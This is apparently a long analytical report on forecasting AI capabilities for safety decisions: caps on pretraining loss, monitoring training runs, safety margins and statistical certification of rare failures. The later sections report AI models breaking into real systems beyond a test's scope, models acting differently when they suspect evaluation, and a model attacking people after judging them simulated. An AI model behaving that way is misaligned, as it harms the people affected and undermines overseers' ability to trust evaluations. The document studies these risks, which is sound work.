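A limit meant only to slow capability growth depends on lower loss making a model more capable when everything else stays the same. Ivanov's fit supports this assumption, and so does Chinchilla's general advantage over Gopher. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 don't contradict it, because their post-training differed so much. Developers who use the limit this way don't need to know which capabilities come next or where the floor is.

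Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They aren't much worried that loss hasn't been linked to practical evaluations or that its floor is unknown, because both problems mainly affect the decision about when to slow down. They think it is already time to do so, since alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate.

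On Ivanov's figures, a gain of ten index points takes about 9 months without a cap on loss and about 17 months with one. Ivanov treats this rough halving of the pace of progress as the most that a cap could achieve, and isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models. A cap would also give developers a reason to move staff and computers from pretraining to post-training, which would speed up the progress that the cap doesn't limit.

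Kaplan sees this shift as a serious problem with limiting loss. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will expand reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The experiments on over-optimization showed that a model can keep raising its score while the true reward falls. A limit that pushed developers towards riskier training could therefore do harm even if it had no other drawbacks.

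Larsen and colleagues reply that neglecting post-training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that a working standard could later add limits on post-training. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the cap covers too little, but it doesn't fully address Kaplan's worry about what developers would do in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues themselves think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems. Kaplan wants to pace development mainly to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and a cap on loss might not prevent that.

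Their own strongest criticism is that a cap on loss could create an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused and can take effect all at once. The cap stops companies from training better base models, but not from discovering how to. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, developers could apply the stored discoveries quickly. Someone could also steal the discoveries and give a rival outside the agreement a sudden advantage.

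Based on Ivanov's figures, a year under the cap would leave the index roughly 6.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to almost six months of ordinary progress. If developers then caught up within three months, the index would rise nearly ten points in that time, about three times the normal pace. Safety staff would have had extra time beforehand, but new abilities would then appear faster than anyone had dealt with before.

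Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because a delay that creates overhang is harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time does good. They also note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies moved computers away from AI research, they could later move them back. They prefer to address this by limiting research on better pretraining methods as well as the training runs themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap compute or require a delay before companies deploy new models, partly because restricting only what companies train lets discoveries accumulate.

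### A limit that marks danger

Using the same limit as a safety threshold requires much more knowledge. Whoever sets it has to choose a loss at which models are still safe, even after the best post-training that anyone will apply while the limit is in force.

If models became dangerous at 170 on the capability index, and a model at the agreed loss currently scored 156, the safety margin would be 14 points. That margin would last about two years at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, or about 19 months at the top of the confidence interval. But o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss, which is more than the whole margin, and OpenAI released both models in 2024. One new training method can therefore eliminate a margin that looks adequate on the average trend. The threshold of 170 is also invented. No one has shown that danger begins at a particular score on a general index,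 and a model could become good at attacking computer networks while improving only slightly on average.

A safety line also needs precise measurements. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is only 3% wide, about as large as the disagreement between the versions of the Chinchilla formula. A different tokenizer can change the loss per token by far more. For example, two models might assign the same probability to a passage of code, with a total loss of 900. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, and it appears to be inside the window.

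Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to correct, and the arithmetic is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models in the example the same score. Kaplan's objection that each company uses its own private code is harder to fix by calculation, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

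Companies might also make a model's loss look worse than its abilities warrant, or change their training methods so much that the loss no longer means the same thing. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the most blatant cases, but say that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most alternatives. In either case, outsiders would need to see how the company trained the model. Pachocki's post does not specify who would do this. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside the companies as well as independent testers, and Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might discourage gaming.

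Developers would also need a reliable way to decide when to train past the limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that they have one or will find one soon, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. A new monitor might meet the agreed milestone by working well on today's models but still fail on models trained past the limit.

A less demanding use would be to treat a particular loss as a signal to begin heavier testing, much as compute thresholds are used to pick models for closer review. Pachocki's call for shared evaluation norms fits this use. If developers prepare new tests for a model at 0.70 and nothing unusual appears until 0.65, they lose little. If a dangerous ability appears at 0.72, the tests will come about eleven months late at the pace of 2022–2025, or about seven weeks late at the pace of 2026. Developers can reduce that risk by starting the tests at a higher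 loss, such as 0.74, even if they don't know the exact loss at which the ability will appear.

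## Deciding whether to start or continue a training run

Before committing to a large training run, and again during it, a company's leaders have to judge whether the run is on course to produce the planned model and whether that model could be dangerous. A forecast of pretraining loss is enough for the first judgment, and engineers are good at making one. For the second, they need an upper bound on what the model will be able to do after post-training, which nobody can yet forecast reliably.

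### Is the run going to plan?

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The engineers fitted a scaling law to the small models and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run. The forecast was very accurate. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that loss extrapolates "with remarkable fidelity".

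Public evidence about the accuracy of training-loss predictions is more limited than confidence in them suggests. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show what each model achieved. To calculate an average error, outsiders would also need the engineers' earlier predictions, and companies have little reason to publish the ones that failed.

Engineers need these forecasts to be accurate to a fraction of a percent. In the learning-rate experiments, a loss gap of 0.0066 corresponded to 17% more compute, yet that gap is only about 0.3% of a loss of 2. The competing versions of the Chinchilla formula disagree by up to ten times that gap, so a developer has to fit its own curve to recent runs that used the same data and methods.

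Suppose engineers expect a loss of 2.10 halfway through a $100 million run, and the errors in their forecasts for similar runs have had a standard deviation of 0.005. A loss of 2.11 would be a reason to keep watching. A loss of 2.15 is ten standard deviations too high, so something has almost certainly gone wrong, such as a software bug, corrupted text or too high a learning rate. The engineers can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the problem began. If it began 40% of the way through, they lose $10 million of training instead of spending another $50 million on a damaged model.

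Some repairs to a training run are routine. In 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions while Google was training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of text.

A loss far below the forecast also needs investigating. Some of the test text may have leaked into the training data, in which case the loss would not reliably measure how well the model predicts new text. Or the training method may work better at large scale than the small runs suggested, in which case any capability forecast that assumed the higher loss would be too low.

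### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before the model was finished. It extrapolated from models with a thousandth of the compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The average improved smoothly, but larger models did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems.

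Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how common such irregularities are. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped. The jumps matter most for safety, because the small models' scores show no sign of them.

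A task can also be predictable in one experiment and unpredictable in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models tested on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One set's results followed a clean curve and the other's didn't, although the two sets shared some training text. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine, just as training neural networks became routine.

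Multiple-choice tests are also unlike most dangerous tasks, in which a model has to produce something that works. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied problems that a model has to solve by writing out an answer. They measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is a useful measure of danger when an attacker can try many times and check each result. They fitted

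−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is the training compute and the other three constants depend on k. Their models were eight from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and one of their tests was a sample of 128 school mathematics problems. To test the formula, they set aside the most expensive model and predicted its results from cheaper ones.

The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts per problem. With one attempt or a hundred, the remaining error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so a true rate of 5% would be forecast as 3.7% or 6.7%. A developer planning a $100 million run can easily afford a $1 million trial run, but experiments with tiny models can't replace it.

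Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported better results. They carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute, without first predicting loss. They used the fit to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model in it. Their average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on school mathematics. However, they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible for forecasting a benchmark, but it means the method can't forecast performance on a task that all the smaller models fail.

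Patel and colleagues partly solve this problem by measuring how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution as it reads. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right next step, so this measure can show progress before the model's score rises. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an openly published model, to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

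The new method had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. Patel and colleagues tested these accuracy forecasts on only one training run. They did not test them on hard reasoning problems or on tasks that a model carries out as an agent, which require the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

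Hu and colleagues trained a neural network that, given the first 20% of a training run, predicted accuracy over the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 points on 66 tasks. Its 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. That is good calibration, but a range designed to miss one time in five can't show that the chance of a dangerous score is below 1%. Conventional fitted curves had errors about four times as large when the type of model changed as on repeats of familiar runs.

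### Forecasting the top of the range

An upper bound is more useful for safety than an average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark and each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, this bound was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

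They fitted these bounds to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the bound was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so the share above it could be anywhere from zero to 4%. A company that relied on the bound to keep the chance of a surprise at 2% might be taking twice that risk.

In mathematics, the bound kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated bound rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training method could raise the bound without more compute. Developers would find out only after more new models than expected had exceeded the old bound, too late to correct the predictions for the first of those models.

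Zhang and colleagues checked the bounds only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered, so the results give a frontier company little evidence about a run larger than any before it. The 98% figure also comes from a large population of models, many made by small teams, and the next model from a leading laboratory is much more likely than a typical one to be in the top 2%.

### When the trend breaks

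People outside a company often forecast how capable its next model will be by extending the trend in its earlier models, and these forecasts can be far off. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 on February 5, 2026. The trend therefore predicted a score of a little under 156 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, on April 7. Mythos Preview scored about 161, gaining 8 points in two months when earlier models had taken about six months to gain as much.

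Anthropic then estimated the new rate of progress at 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, and 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. Over six months, the old rate gives a gain of about 8 points, and the two new rates give about 14 and 34. Anyone who switched to a faster rate would also have been wrong about the next model, because Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

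Anthropic attributed the jump to research by its staff, with little help from AI, and shared the details only with outside reviewers. The company's own forecast was presumably more accurate than the trend, because its researchers knew what they had changed. Regulators and rival companies lacked that information. Such jumps may not be rare. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, says that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

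A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, measured its errors on later data, and repeated this as they added more models. They judged the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead.

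On three of the four measures of capability, progress had clearly accelerated. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before they existed. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth.

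The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that had accelerated mostly covered programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether a break-in succeeded, so skill at cyberattacks may follow the faster trend, while abilities that are harder to check may not.

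In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that these growth rates mean much. An index such as Epoch's is built on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as models improve. A different curve could fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. The 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may therefore not represent the same improvement as 8 points lower on the scale. METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take human experts, spaces the models very differently. If it were the true scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

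Lewis accepts that the order of the models is roughly right, and a safety limit depends mostly on order. If a model has a 99% chance of scoring below 165, it has the same chance of scoring below the equivalent limit on any stretched scale that keeps the order. The objection is more damaging to the forecasting methods, because stretching the scale can bend a straight trend and skew errors that followed a bell curve. This is a good reason to set limits on specific dangerous tasks, where a score has a practical meaning, and to use a general index only as a rough guide.

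### How large the margin has to be

A company can allow for forecast errors by keeping a safety margin between the forecast f and the level T at which the model would be dangerous. It can start the run if

T − f ≥ q × s

where s is the typical size of an error and q depends on how small the chance of overshooting has to be. The break-even rule gives that chance.

If errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, s is the standard deviation. In that case, the company needs a q of 2.33 for a 1% chance of overshooting and 3.09 for a 0.1% chance. If errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, q rises to 4.54 and 10.2. The table uses an invented s of 2 index points and converts the margins into months at the old trend of 15.7 points a year.

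| Chance of overshooting | Shape of errors | q | Margin (index points) | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Normal | 2.33 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | Normal | 3.09 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 1% | Heavy-tailed | 4.54 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | Heavy-tailed | 10.2 | 20.4 | 15.6 |

Part of the difference arises because s is a scale unit for the heavy-tailed curve, whose standard deviation is 1.73 times s. If both curves had a standard deviation of 2 points, the heavy-tailed margins would be 5.2 and 11.8 points. The shape of the errors would then hardly affect the margin at 1% but would nearly double it at 0.1%.

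Mythos Preview exceeded the trend by about 5.4 points, or 2.7 times the assumed s. An overshoot that large would happen about once in 290 forecasts with normal errors, and about once in 27 with the heavy-tailed errors in the table. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one such overshoot is 7% with normal errors and 53% with heavy-tailed errors. One overshoot can't establish which distribution is right, but a company that assumes normal errors after April 2026 ought to explain why.

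Better post-training can use up the whole margin, as it can with a limit on loss. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than any margin in the table.

### What companies require, and what Amodei proposes

Companies have generally used simpler rules than this. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, required tests for dangerous abilities each time effective compute quadrupled, even in the middle of a run. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as extra compute. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level at which the tests would trigger a warning and the level at which a model would be dangerous. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, as the estimates used for compute thresholds suggest, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a sixfold buffer equals nearly seven months of progress. That is about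 the margin in the table for a 1% chance with heavy-tailed errors, so the old rule was reasonable if a 1% risk was acceptable.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. The company doesn't need to predict whether a model will reach the High level, because it can test the finished model before release. The Critical requirement applies during training, so the company has to predict when the model will reach that level or test often enough to catch it.

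Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at a doubling of the overall pace of progress. In an informal, voluntary poll in spring 2026, the company's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic concluded that overall progress had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power. By November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An estimate that close to the threshold leaves almost no margin for error.

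Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down without waiting for better forecasts. In September, he called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies, and would let the government block risky training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors.

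These measures need very different predictions. A company can comply with a waiting period without forecasting anything, as long as it can tell that a model has advanced the frontier. A power to block training depends on the kind of forecast that nobody makes well, so the burden of proof would decide many cases. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 155, danger begins at 160, and s is again 2 points. The chance of overshooting is about 0.6% with normal errors and 4.4% with heavy-tailed ones. If the government has to show that danger is likely, the run goes ahead. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, the decision depends on whether the errors are normal or heavy-tailed, and the developer's record is too short to establish which.

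Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers could continue working with the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

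Even a short wait gives testers some time with the finished model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed over 18,000 security issues, and will extend the delay if progress is insufficient. Delays like this widen the safety margin without changing the forecast, because better security raises the level of capability that the company can handle safely.

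The evaluators inside companies could also improve the forecasts. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). If developers gave these evaluators their capability forecasts before each run, the evaluators could score them afterwards, as Chan proposed for prediction evaluations. In a few years, a full record of errors would replace the invented s in the table.

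### Testing while the run continues

A company can test checkpoints during a training run, so it doesn't have to rely on the forecast it made at the start. Patel and colleagues forecast final accuracy to within 2.4 points on average using only the first 6% of a run. On a $100 million run, that much training costs about $6 million. A company willing to lose $6 million can start with a poor forecast if it is confident that the model won't become dangerous in that first 6%. This is usually easy to show, because such an early checkpoint will probably be weaker than the company's existing models.

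Suppose a forecast made before the run has an s of 6 points, and one made from early checkpoints has an s of 2. With heavy-tailed errors and a 1% limit, the margin falls from 27 points to 9. Many runs that look too risky at the start would prove acceptable, and the company would identify the others before spending most of the money.

This works only if the company acts on the results in time. If testers spend two weeks on a checkpoint while a 100-day run continues, the model will receive another 14% of its training before they report. The company can pause the run during the tests or add the expected progress to its margin. A checkpoint from the middle of a run will also not show everything the model has learned, because the scheduled fall in the learning rate towards the end reduces the loss further.

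The larger gap comes from post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models' scores with the best scores that post-trained models reached on the same compute. The pretrained models were already close on MMLU-Pro but far behind in mathematics and in following instructions. A test in the middle of pretraining may therefore give a fair idea of what a model knows about, say, dangerous pathogens, but it will be much less useful for predicting whether the finished model could plan and carry out a long attack.

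A strong pretrained model can even end up behind a weaker one after post-training. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149. A company that judged the two models by their pretraining would have worried more about GPT-4.5, even though o3 ended up more capable.

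Testers can narrow this gap by giving each checkpoint a short round of post-training before testing it. This shows what current methods would add, but not what a longer run or a new method would. There is some evidence that developers can also forecast progress during post-training. Patel and colleagues tracked a reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B through this stage and predicted their measures of its progress at nearly twice the training compute. Their average error was about 4% of the range over which each measure had moved, though they studied only one small model on five benchmarks.

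Reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside its pretraining loss. Pretraining tests can't measure the first three, so a company should treat starting reinforcement learning as a separate decision, with a new forecast and a new margin. This is also a convenient point to stop, because the pretrained model is complete and the company loses only time by waiting.

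## Certifying a model for deployment

A company that is unsure about a training run can pause it and lose only time. Once the company releases a model, a huge number of strangers use it, and some of the harm they might do with it is irreversible. To certify the model, the company needs to know how often the model will fail severely across all those uses. Such failures can be so rare that testers never see one, so certification requires more accurate predictions than the other three decisions do.

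Rare dangerous answers barely affect a model's average score. If one answer in a million scores zero out of 100 because it helps someone build a weapon, the average falls by at most 0.0001 points.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each query with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it answers n test queries without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

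Testers who see no failures want to know how large p could still be. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any p that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. At the boundary,

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean queries, the testers can put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. To lower that bound to one in a million, they need about 3 million clean queries. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million queries in total.

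Developers can afford a test of 3 million queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An exchange with 250 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.2 cents, so the test costs about $66,000, plus the cost of checking the answers.

But one in a million isn't rare enough. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. To show that the average is below one failure a day, the developer would need to run 3 billion queries without a failure, which would cost $66 million. Showing that it is below one failure a decade would take about 11 trillion queries and cost about $240 billion.

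Most failures would not end in disaster, because other things have to go wrong too. With a thousand failures a day, or 365,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be about 31% if one failure in a million led to disaster, and about 0.04% if one in a billion did. The developer therefore also has to know what else must go wrong before a bad answer causes harm, and counting clean queries doesn't help with that.

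### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because software that can bring down an airliner must average less than one failure per 10⁹ hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined this requirement. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to confirm this rate, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

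Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem, such as having three teams each write the same program and having the aircraft follow whatever at least two of the versions agree on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would fail together in about three of every 10 billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming the failures were independent would take at least as much testing as the original claim required.

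Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. For that person, the chance of another s hours without a failure is

t / (t + s)

so the chance of another t hours is only 50%. The formula works for queries as well as hours. After 3 million clean queries, this person should expect a first day of a billion queries to pass without a failure with a probability of just 0.3%. Anyone who wants better odds needs much more testing or other grounds for confidence, such as the quality of the developers' methods. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds could support a claim as strong as 10⁻⁹.

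Cars need less reliability than airliners, but demonstrating it through test driving would still take years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The paper concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the public began using the cars, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence arrived.

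### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Unlike with a car, testers can put a language model in the same situation thousands of times and measure how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to predict failures too rare to appear in their tests.

The study measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test draws one answer and records only whether it was bad. A query that gets a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always pass this test, but its elicitation probability of 0.0001 shows that it is riskier than a query at one in a billion. Testers can estimate the probability by generating many answers and counting the bad ones. They can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful text directly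 from the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its tokens.

Jones and colleagues then converted each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and took the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among such scores. If S is the share of queries that score at least ψ, then for high enough scores

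ln S = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. The researchers fitted this straight line to the ten points and extended it. To predict the riskiest query out of n, they set S to 1/n and solved for ψ.

In practice, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved, so it should keep halving, giving a probability of 10⁻² at 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ at 100,000. A developer who drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about 10% of the time.

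To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making the substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the results on 90,000.

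A factor of ten is a large error, and the average error in the riskiest-query tests was even larger, at about a factor of 50. The method erred more often in the safer direction. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions as bad, the method's average error was about a factor of 1.5.

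The researchers also tested for misbehaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or keep it from being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does elsewhere.

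All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, because checking them against billions of queries would cost too much. They expect the line to continue, since a billion queries is only a few steps further along a logarithmic scale.

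A small error in the slope changes the result a great deal over those few steps. Suppose the developer in the example above serves a billion queries a day and wants to know how many would have an elicitation probability above one half. The answer is about 185 a day if the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, but about 3 if it shrinks by a factor of 1.6. A slope fitted to ten points has a standard error of around a third, which is about the difference between those two cases. The method is therefore a good way to discover that a clean test was misleading, but a weak basis for promising that a failure will not happen.

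### Searching users, identical copies and suspicious models

The rule of three and the extrapolation both assume that users send queries at random. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's replies. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can post it online, and thousands of people can then paste it into the same model. A failure that would occur once in a billion random queries may therefore become common within a day.

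One certification covers every copy of a model because all copies have the same parameters. For the same reason, a flaw in the model is present in every conversation at once, and a test covers less than its number of trials suggests. If testers draw 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts and see no failures, they have run 3 million trials but tried only 3,000 situations, so they can show only that fewer than 0.1% of situations are dangerous.

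Failure rates can vary enormously between situations. In a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had also searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe, which puts the rate at one per 120 million. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which the models had internet access even though they had been told they did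 not. The average over all 481 million transcripts would therefore badly underestimate the danger in those tests.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes. If that share held across 3 million clean trials, only 120,000 would show no such suspicion, which would support a bound of one in 40,000 instead of one in a million. Even in those trials, the model could have suspected a test without writing it down.

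A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, so Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Awareness of a test could make behaviour better or worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It frequently did so even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such attacks as evidence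 of a fault even when the model believed that nothing was real. A clean result from a suspicious model deserves less trust, because a model with something to hide would also behave well in a test.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

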